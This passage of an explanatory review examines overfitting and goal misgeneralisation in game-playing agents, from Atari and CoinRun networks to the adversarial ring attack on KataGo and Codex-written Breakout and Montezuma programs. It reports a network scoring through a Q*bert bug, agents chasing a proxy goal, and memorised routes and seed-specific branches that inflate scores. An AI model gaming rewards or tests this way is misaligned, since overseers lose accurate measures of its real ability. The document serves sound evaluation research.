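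The Brute earns its points under the normal rules of the game, whereas the Q\*bert network earned most of its points from a bug. Fixing the bug would eliminate the network's high score, even from a start where the trick had always worked, but a stored route through the normal game would still earn its points. The Q\*bert case is therefore specification gaming even under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition. The jumping strategy is less clear-cut, because the game awarded those points as programmed. Whether they count depends on whether the designers wanted a high score or completed levels.

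The network may still have needed precise timing to trigger the bug, which would explain the 22 failures. Machado and colleagues had already mentioned, citing another researcher, that a perfectly timed sequence of actions could exploit bugs in Q\*bert. Sticky actions might therefore have made the exploit rarer, but the points it earned would still not have been legitimate.

### Playing the same game in another mode

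Testing whether an agent has learned more than one fixed version of a game requires changing the game. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty levels, which Machado and colleagues added to the ALE. These modes make a useful test because their designers made them to entertain people rather than to confirm a theory about artificial intelligence.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new networks on each of those modes for the same length of time. In Freeway, the default-trained network scored 31.4 in the default mode. It scored 15.8 in a mode with the same vehicles, some of which speed up and slow down, while a network trained on that mode scored 29.9. In a mode with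 faster traffic, more vehicles and some buses, the default-trained network scored 0.2.

The size of a drop in score is hard to interpret if the new mode is also more difficult. In the mode with buses, for example, a network trained on that mode from the start scored only 4.8. Comparing the transferred network with a newly trained one partly corrects for this, and in most modes the transferred network scored well below the newly trained one. In a Space Invaders mode where the shields move from side to side, the transferred network scored 259 and the other 754.

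Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway network every 500,000 frames during its training. In two of the three other modes, its score rose and then fell while it continued to learn the default mode. The decline did not show in the default-mode score. This pattern is typical of overfitting and suggests that an earlier version of the network would have done better in those two modes. These networks trained with sticky actions, which make the controls unreliable, but they still learned to depend on other features of the default game.

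Two standard techniques against overfitting are penalising large weights in the network and switching off random parts of it during training. Together they raised the score in the mode with buses from 0.2 to 5.8, but in Breakout, where the new mode hides the bricks, the score fell from 43.4 to 31.0. Further training helped much more in the mode with buses, where a network first trained with these techniques in the default mode reached 25.4 after another 50 million frames. A network trained only on the mode with buses reached 7.5 after 100 million frames. The first network had therefore learned something reusable in the default mode, even though its policy had failed when applied directly.

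### Simpler games, lower scores

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games that gives testers more control over what changes. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the emulator's memory while a game is running. It can recolour an object, stop the traffic or remove the enemies. By 2025 the collection contained more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated overfitting from difficulty by concentrating on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. An agent that has learned the game properly should then score as well as before or better. A lower score suggests that the agent was relying on something incidental.

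In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by watching the opponent. The altered version leaves the agent's task unchanged but removes this clue by keeping the opponent's paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent.

The researchers tested networks trained with six methods, most of them for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They ran 30 games per version and averaged the middle half of the scores. The table gives some of the results for DQN and two other well-known methods, PPO and IMPALA. Each cell shows the score in the original game, then the score in the altered game.

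| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
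| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The drops varied in size, and some were nearly total. In Breakout, red bricks made little difference, but a red paddle and ball ruined the score, probably because the networks could no longer detect the two most important objects. In Star Gunner, two of the three networks scored higher when the game was made easier. Averaged over all the variations, every method's score fell, although IMPALA still scored above human experts.

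In Kangaroo, the networks seem to have learned the wrong goal. The player, a mother kangaroo, has to reach her joey at the top of the screen and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and coconuts makes the route safe, yet the networks then scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Sticky actions could not have revealed this, because they leave the monkeys in place.

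The researchers also asked people to play 15 of the games. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 altered games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change replaces the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten of the same 15 games, and the other networks generally did worse than IMPALA.

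This comparison exaggerates the difference between people and networks. The researchers chose the 15 changes because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how agents handle altered games in general. People also played the altered game last and could keep learning as they played, while the networks could not. But a little extra practice doesn't explain why a network that wins at Pong by a wide margin loses heavily when its opponent becomes less active.

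Programs written by coding agents usually work from the positions of objects, not raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that work this way. Recolouring hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores. The most robust were the SCoBots, which choose moves with a decision tree over the objects' properties and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Working from a list of objects protects a program from irrelevant changes in appearance, but the program can still use the wrong object. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found agents with readable policies that also relied on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

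Two papers from October 2026 build on this approach. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* trains agents on 13 original Atari games and then tests them on HackAtari versions. *JAXtari* rebuilds more than 45 of the games in software that runs many copies at high speed, and supplies each with ready-made changes to its appearance or rules. However, the speed makes it easier to train on the altered games. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit HackAtari's particular changes as the collection becomes popular.

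## CoinRun, Procgen and Go, where levels or opponents changed

A game that builds each level from a seed is much harder to exhaust than HackAtari's fixed list of changes. OpenAI introduced one, CoinRun, in 2018, and other researchers later moved the goal in its levels. In Go, where the board stays the same, researchers changed the opponent.

These experiments all trained neural networks, which improve by adjusting numerical weights rather than by rewriting code. The main ones date from 2018 to 2024 and no longer show what current AI systems can do. They are still useful as controlled measurements because the researchers changed one part of the test and kept the rest the same.

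### CoinRun and the number of training levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes CoinRun as a deliberately simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the game, and only the coin earns a reward. The generator picks each level's difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The seed fixes all these choices. There are 2^32 seeds (about 4.3 billion), so the researchers could make as many levels as they wanted and be almost certain that the test levels were new.

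The researchers trained networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply in which every game used a new level. Every network trained for 256 million steps. With unlimited levels, this allowed about two million games, so a network with 100 levels must have played each level about 20,000 times, and a network with 16,000 levels about 125 times. The researchers then tested the networks on new levels without further training. They ran the whole experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

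The table gives the average percentage of levels solved by a small network with three convolutional layers, taken from early Atari research, and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
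| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Very little of the difference between the columns is due to luck. Each result comes from 10,000 games per network, so the standard error is at most half a percentage point, and the table averages the five repeats instead of reporting the best. Trained on 100 levels, both networks overfitted by about 33 points. They still solved two thirds of the levels they had never seen, so they had not simply stored routes.

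The deeper network's gap shrank to 7 points with 2,000 levels and almost disappeared with 16,000. The small network's gap also shrank, from 33 points to less than 2, but about a third of that reduction came from a lower training score. The gap can therefore shrink by more than the score on new levels rises, so both figures are needed to judge improvement.

The number of training levels needed to perform equally well on new ones depends heavily on the game. The researchers also tested two games in which the player has to remember where it has been. In a larger version of CoinRun with many coins scattered over platforms, networks trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the gap had nearly closed. In randomly generated mazes where the player sees only the nearby squares, networks trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes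 but 87% of new ones. It took about 128,000 training mazes to close that gap.

These figures are a poor guide to how many levels a coding agent needs, since its general knowledge may let it write a program that works on new levels after seeing very few. But an observer could not tell from a perfect score on those few levels whether the program would work on others.

### What regularisation achieved

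*Regularisation* techniques discourage overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues tried several on the deeper network with 500 training levels, where there was plenty of overfitting. Penalising large weights narrowed the gap, and switching off random parts of the network narrowed it by less. Farebrother and colleagues used both techniques on Atari games. Covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between the network's layers. Combining three techniques did only slightly better than the best single one, which suggested to the researchers that all of them address much the same cause.

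Choosing moves more randomly helped more than any of these. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the network's move with a random one. In another, training rewarded the network for keeping its choices varied. Each change improved results on new levels, but the researchers had little success combining randomness with the other techniques and could not explain why.

Cobbe and colleagues measured how random moves during training affect what a network learns, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that sticky actions leave an agent free to memorise a layout. An agent that is regularly knocked off its route has to look at the screen to recover, and some of what it learns that way will be useful on other levels. Random moves are still not a good test for memorisation. The same paper cites earlier experiments with generated mazes in which sticky actions and random starts often failed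 to prevent memorisation, and it showed up only on new mazes.

### Procgen's sixteen games

To find out whether the pattern held beyond CoinRun, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a new CoinRun. In each game, a generator chooses the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. For each game, the researchers trained networks for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from the full range.

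The networks overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games the *training* score also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers think this is because the generator produces both easy and hard levels, so a network trained on many levels can learn a skill on the easy ones and use it on the hard ones, which is more effective than learning each level separately.

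Another experiment imitated the way Atari games present their levels. The network always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and went back to the start when it failed. It became competent at the first several levels in most games, although it rarely got beyond the twentieth. The researchers then put the levels in random order, and the networks turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. (SelfImprove-Bench later compared fixed and random instances for language-model agents.)

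To limit the computing required, the researchers recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 at an easier setting. The easier version is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for instance, trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later ones.

### Comparing the gap with random play

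Some of the gaps in the standard Procgen test were small only because the network played badly on both sets of levels. To check for this with little compute, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes running a player that chooses moves at random on the same levels and reporting its score beside the gap.

In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, the random player averaged 3.28 on new levels at the easy setting, so it must have reached the coin in about a third of them. A success rate of 67% on new levels, like that of the networks trained on 100 levels in 2018, looks less impressive if random play achieves half as much. (The two experiments drew on different mixes of levels, so this comparison is only rough.)

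In Heist, a game about collecting keys and opening locks, networks trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on new levels, no better than the random player's 3.15. After 25 million steps, their score on the training levels had risen to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but their score on new levels had not changed.

Keshari also shows that the result depends on how the tester chooses moves from a trained network's output, a detail few researchers mention. The network gives each possible move a probability, and the tester can either sample a move according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same networks on the same new levels averaged 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable move, while random play averaged 1.17. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable move was better. In Miner, a player that always takes the most probable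 move may repeat a failing sequence until time runs out, but Keshari did not isolate the cause.

Of twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari examined, eleven tested on new levels. All eleven sampled moves at random for this kind of network, and nine did so without explicitly setting that rule in the test code. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. The study used short training runs and six networks per game at the 8-million-step budget, so its individual scores are weak evidence of what well-trained networks can do. The random player is just as easy to run beside a code policy, and would show whether a score of, say, 30% on held-out levels is better than random play.

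### The limits of one generator

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels overcame overfitting to individual levels but could replace it with overfitting to the generator's style. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator cannot detect this second kind of overfitting, because new seeds change only what the generator varies.

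One way to improve generalisation is to train on levels from several generators. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate maps from four generators. A robot trained on all four had the highest average success rate. It beat the specialists, which had each trained on one map type, on two of the types and came within 0.4 percentage points of them on the other two. According to the paper, variety of generators is the most important factor in generalisation. Mazes were still hard for every robot, because getting out of a dead end requires planning several steps ahead and the robots reacted only to what their sensors currently detected. When the researchers gave the robot directions from a path-planning algorithm, its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. More varied training maps would probably not have raised the low maze score, even though it looked like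 a sign of poor generalisation.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun's level generator always put the coin at the far right, so a player that ran to the end of the level collected it. The networks that solved 98% of new levels in 2018 could have learned either to fetch the coin or to run right, and their scores would have been the same.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether networks learned to reach the coin or to run to the right-hand end. They trained them on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million steps, with the coin always against the wall at that end. They then placed the coin at random in other places that the player could reach. The networks avoided the obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation. As with the corner-seeking maze program described earlier, testing on more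 levels of the old kind could not have revealed the problem, because both goals earn the same reward when the coin is at the end.

Even with the coin moved, the raw score can mislead, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its standard network collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the paper's baseline agent. The difference could easily come from the trained network's skill at staying alive. The network ran past the coin when the coin was not directly in its path. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often a player that could not see the coin would touch it by accident.

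Another experiment tested whether the network was heading for the wall, which had always been next to the coin in training. The wall was made permeable, and the network went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training had also produced a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate peaked just before the wall and did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone who inspected the critic to infer the network's goal would have concluded that the goal was the wall, and would have been wrong about how the network behaved.

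### How much variation corrects the goal

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the networks were far less likely to miss it and run to the end, and larger shares reduced this failure further. (Langosco and colleagues give the exact rates only in a graph.) But that 2% was about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. For a coding agent with 20 training games, 2% would be less than one game.

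Shah and colleagues found that training need not include every coin position. Networks trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the networks kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

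Varying the position still leaves other ambiguities. In another maze, the goal during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the network went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and more mazes with yellow lines could not have taught it to prefer lines. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this design, with mazes built around goal objects that have three possible colours and four possible shapes.

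All these remedies require the designer to think of the right thing to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary find it. They define a policy's *regret* on a level θ as

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score, so regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible play. Suppose that one training maze in 1,000 has its exit away from the corner, and that a corner-seeking program scores 1 on ordinary mazes and 0 on the exceptional ones. Its average regret is 0.001, which is small enough for training to overlook. An adversary that chooses mazes to make the regret as large as possible will serve only the exceptional ones, where the regret is 1, and the program has to change.

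The paper proves that this works in the ideal case. If a policy's regret against the strongest adversary is within ε of the minimum, its expected score is within ε of the best possible on *any* mix of levels from the same space. In experiments, current methods based on the idea produced goal misgeneralisation less often than random sampling, but did not eliminate it. The proof also assumes that the generator can produce the exceptional levels and that the scorer marks them correctly. If the generator could only make levels with the coin at the end, training would not correct a policy that runs right regardless of where the coin is.

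### The attack on KataGo

In a two-player game, an adversary can attack an agent by playing against it. In Go, players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

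Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn, and started a new network with random weights.
2. The new network played game after game against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves.
3. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. It could query that network on any position but could not see the weights.
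4. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one with more search.

The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

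Repeating the attack on the protected version produced an adversary with a different method. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, gradually surrounds the ring, and captures all of it at once. KataGo apparently evaluates the ring as safe even when it is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

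This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search (and without the passing rule). It won 97.3% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from 50 games each and could be off by about 12 points. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

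People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer, including games where he gave it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several strong Go programs in the same way. The published evidence is about experts and does not show that a casual player could do it. Amateurs can beat the adversary itself, which plays very poor Go.

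The adversary is itself an example of overfitting. It won 97% of its games against the opponent it was trained to beat, one of the strongest Go players in the world, but it was worse at Go than an amateur. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A coding agent that tunes a program against one fixed opponent could produce a similarly narrow player, and the win rate against that opponent alone would not reveal the weakness.

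### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with threatened rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, even when that network used 4,096 visits, by using a slightly different ring.

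Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the KataGo developer's ongoing training on dangerous positions. In the second, they trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each defence.

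| Defence | Adversary's method | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Dangerous positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Dangerous positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
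| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none made it safe. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, was effective at 512 visits of search but nearly useless at 4,096. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture, also became less effective when KataGo searched more.

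The repeated success of the ring is the more informative result. The ring's size and position changed from one adversary to the next, as did the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, and a novice can learn the general defence from a short explanation. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on and then failed on the next variety, much as the CoinRun networks mastered 100 levels and failed on a third of new ones. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistakes both sides make.

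Later work outside Go supports testing each defence with attackers made for it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and ran the same 432 attackers against each. The most damaging 5% of attackers overlapped little between agents. An agent that survives the attacks that defeated its predecessor may therefore still be vulnerable to others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute because it searches directly for game situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent.

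### Is defeat by an adversary a fair test of skill?

One can object that this is too strict. Go is too complex for anyone to play perfectly, so every player has some weakness, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a test that every player would eventually fail cannot rank them. The conditions also favoured the adversary, which could practise against a frozen opponent for as long as needed and consult that opponent's network during play. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would try something else. KataGo is also as good as it was before the attack for someone who wants a strong practice opponent or a second opinion on a game.

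Tseng and colleagues partly answer this objection by using three criteria that can rank programs by degree, instead of requiring perfection. They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing power it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether extra search during play removes the weakness. KataGo does badly on the first, since people easily see the danger to the ring. The defended versions improved on the other two.

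Whether worst-case play matters depends on who chooses the situations. The average score is the right measure when they come from a generator or ordinary opponents, and a weakness that turns up once in a million games barely affects it. But an opponent that can search for weaknesses will steer every game towards the one it finds, so the average over ordinary games no longer predicts the result. The expert's victories show that such an opponent doesn't need access to the program's network, or even a computer, once somebody has published the method.

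The StarCraft II programs that Huang and Xiao describe beat the game's built-in opponents, which do not study the programs or adapt between matches. A perfect record is good evidence of how the programs would do in more matches against the same opponents, but it does not show how the programs would do against a player who had read their code.

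## Codex writing rule-based programs for Atari

Codex, running OpenAI's model GPT-5.4, wrote the Breakout program in *Learning Beyond Gradients* as ordinary Python code with no neural network. A reader can therefore trace each gain in the score to particular lines and ask whether those lines would help in any game of Breakout or only in the games Codex used for tuning.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player loses a life by missing the ball. There are two walls worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864.

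### From 99 points to 864

Codex first located the ball, paddle and bricks on the screen by their colours, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that matched their positions. It also tested what the buttons did. After about 9,500 steps of these checks, it wrote its first complete program, which scored 99.

The central calculation predicts where a falling ball will land. A ball 90 pixels above the paddle that falls 2 pixels per step will arrive in 45 steps. If it starts at x = 120 and moves 3 pixels to the right per step, it would reach x = 255 without walls. With a wall at x = 150, the program reflects the path and sends the paddle to x = 2 × 150 − 255 = 45. According to the log, the version that scored 387 had no "tunnel offset", presumably an adjustment to the aim meant to open a gap in the bricks.

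At 387 points the program returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Weng remarks that a person might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns. Codex studied the video and the last few dozen steps and identified the loop as the problem. It added a rule that moves the paddle slightly to one side when the score has not changed for a long time, which knocks the ball onto a new path. The score rose to 507.

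The next problem was a fast ball that had already dropped to the paddle's level. The paddle ran too far ahead of it and missed. Codex halved the lead, and the score jumped to 839.

Many of the changes Codex tried next had no effect. It finally made progress by correcting the loop-breaking rule, which was still pulling the paddle aside when the ball was about to land. Once the first wall is gone, the new version gradually cancels the sideways shift as the ball approaches. It also corrects for the short delay between pressing a button and the paddle moving.

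| Score | Rule | Main constants in the published command |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | Move to the predicted landing point | Tolerate an error of 3 pixels |
| 507 | Break loops | After 1,024 steps without points, shift the aim by 12 or 6 pixels, changing the shift every 256 steps |
| 839 | Reduce the lead on fast, low balls | At a falling speed of 3 pixels per step or more, lead by 3 steps of ball movement instead of 6 |
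| 864 | Cancel the shift near the paddle; correct for delay | From 432 points, cancel the shift over the last 8 steps and correct the paddle's position by 2 pixels |

The rules in the table are mostly general. Any game with a paddle and a bouncing ball requires predicting where the ball will land, and in many such games the ball can get stuck in a loop. The constants are fitted to Breakout, but those that match the ball's speed and the paddle's delay should keep working, because both are the same in every ordinary game of Breakout. The reasons for waiting 1,024 steps or shifting the aim by 12 pixels are less clear. Those values may suit Breakout in general, or they may just happen to suit the games that Codex tested.

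The published commands also let the 839-point version play for up to 27,000 steps and the 864-point version for up to 108,000, so the commands alone do not show how much of the last 25 points came from the new code rather than the extra time.

### Three perfect games

Weng reports that the final program scored 864 in each of three games. The post does not give the seeds, so readers cannot tell whether they differed. The published commands for this program and the three earlier versions each play a single game on seed 0.

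The program's published rules involve no random choices, so the three games were identical unless the set-up introduced randomness. The post does not specify whether the Breakout program ran with sticky actions, which make the controls slightly unreliable. The published commands have no option for them, and Weng's instructions for a later batch of Atari runs switched them off. Even without sticky actions, a random wait at the start of each game would have made the games differ.

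In a fully repeatable game, each version of the program always gets the same score. Changing a constant by a single pixel can alter the ball's path and every bounce that follows, so the change may raise the score through a lucky sequence of bounces without making the program better at Breakout. Replaying the same game cannot reveal this, because the same bounces occur again.

The program is nevertheless different from a stored route, since it uses the ball's position to recalculate at every step. A second version supports this. Codex replaced the memory readings with positions measured from the screen image and kept the rest of the controller. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. To reach 864, Codex made the sideways shift fade near the paddle throughout the game, so the 432-point threshold was not essential. Weng warns against describing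 this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory readings.

There seems to be no published test of Weng's programs with sticky actions or on altered games. Sticky actions would probably not ruin the Breakout program, because it can correct the paddle's position after a late move. But its 2-pixel correction assumes a constant delay, and sticky actions would make the delay vary. Changing the colours would affect only the version that reads the screen. That version might not find the paddle or the ball if both were red, a change that made the networks of Blüml and colleagues fail.

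### Ten seeds in VizDoom and one in Montezuma's Revenge

VizDoom is a research version of the first-person shooter Doom. In one of its scenarios, Codex's program shoots monsters when it sees them, looks for supplies when health or ammunition runs low, and otherwise explores. Early versions used the map, hidden information about objects, and special branches for particular seeds. According to Weng, the final version uses none of these and works from the screen and public game variables such as health and ammunition. Over ten seeds it averaged 557 points (standard error about 29), with scores from 440 to 715.

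A branch written for a particular seed is a form of overfitting, so the final program, which has no such branches, is a clear improvement on one that does. But Codex developed the program by running ten seeds at a time and studying videos of the failures. If the average of 557 comes from those same ten seeds, it is a score on training games and does not measure a generalisation gap. Running the finished program on ten new seeds would be an easy way to check for one.

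Weng also applied the method to simulated robots. The best score for Ant, a four-legged robot, was 6,146, from a single episode. Over five episodes, the program averaged 6,006 with a high of 6,146, so the single-episode score overstated its performance by about 2%. HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, averaged 11,837 over five seeds, and its lowest score was within 1% of the average. The programs' results evidently do not depend on one lucky start. Both programs need a simulator, because they test short plans in a copy of the robot's world before each move. At one stage the Ant program compared 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. The log's step count appears to include only the real steps.

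In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer must climb, jump and collect keys in a long, precise sequence before earning any points. A first search brought the explorer closer to the key but scored nothing. A later run reached 400 points with the stored route described earlier, which takes 1,769 steps on seed 10001. If each of the route's 86 compound moves begins with a new action, the chance that all of them would start on time under sticky actions is about 2 in 100 billion. The route might still work after some delays, but it has no way to recover from a fall.

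The number of seeds probably helps explain why the two programs turned out so differently. A fixed route is little use to a program that must do well from ten different starts, but it can be the easiest way to score from one repeatable start. Weng sees the Montezuma result as a limit of simple if-then rules, and suggests that such games need reusable sequences of moves and a way to resume the plan after a failure.

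In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng acknowledges that code can overfit to seeds, details of the environment or loopholes in the tests. Weng argues that a combination of simplifying the code, checking that old abilities still work and testing on several seeds restrains overfitting. The VizDoom, Ant and HalfCheetah results are relevant to the last of these measures because each covers five or ten starts. However, Weng does not compare scores on the tuning seeds with scores on new ones, or a simplified program with the longer one it replaced.

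The Montezuma route is evidence that simplifying code does not by itself prevent memorisation. It came from runs in which Codex had instructions to simplify and re-test the code after every new best score. A stored route passes that re-test as easily as a sound strategy. Tests of old abilities have the same weakness if they use the same games, because they preserve lucky or memorised behaviour along with real skill.

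### Four summaries of 342 runs

To test how well the method works beyond a few chosen games, Weng ran Codex on 57 Atari games, with two kinds of input (the screen image or the console's memory) and three repeats of each, for a total of 342 runs. Codex received no hints during the runs. Each run could use up to 20 million frames, and the instructions forbade Codex to train a neural network or read the games' source code.

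Weng compares the results with published runs of PPO, the neural-network method that appeared earlier in the HackAtari tests. Scores are human-normalised, where 0 is usually random play and 1 is a human player's score. The table gives the median over the 57 games, calculated in four ways.

| Codex runs included | Codex | PPO, OpenAI Baselines | PPO, CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory input, after about 9.7 million steps | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
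| Image input, after about 9.7 million steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Better input for each game, at the end | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Best single run for each game, at the end | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

(The PPO figures in the first two rows are readings at 10 million steps. The post does not explain why they differ from those in the last two.)

Codex is behind both versions of PPO in the first two rows, between them in the third and ahead of both in the fourth. The fourth row uses the best of six Codex runs on each game. Even if all six programs were equally good, the best of six noisy scores would be about 1.27 standard deviations above the average. Weng gives no best-run figure for PPO, so the fourth row does not show which method is better.

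The 1.18 figure is still useful to somebody who wants one good program for each game and can make six attempts. But that person has to do all six runs, and could equally train six PPO networks and keep the best. Weng gives the other figures alongside 1.18 and says that comparing the best runs does not replace comparing the methods throughout training.

The evidence that Codex learns from less play is stronger. After about one million steps, its median was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, clearly above both versions of PPO. Neither figure relies on picking the best run. Codex did relatively well in Tennis and Bowling, but PPO was far ahead in Atlantis and Road Runner.

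These comparisons count only steps in the game. As Weng points out, they leave out the work a large language model does to read logs, write code and inspect videos. They also leave out what GPT-5.4 learned before the experiment, which may well have included Breakout strategy, whereas a PPO network starts with no knowledge of the game. *Code to Control* (2026), which also uses a language model to write Atari programs, reports using 120 model calls and 487,000 tokens for six games. Its programs outscored PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps on all six games, but PPO caught up on three of them with far more training.

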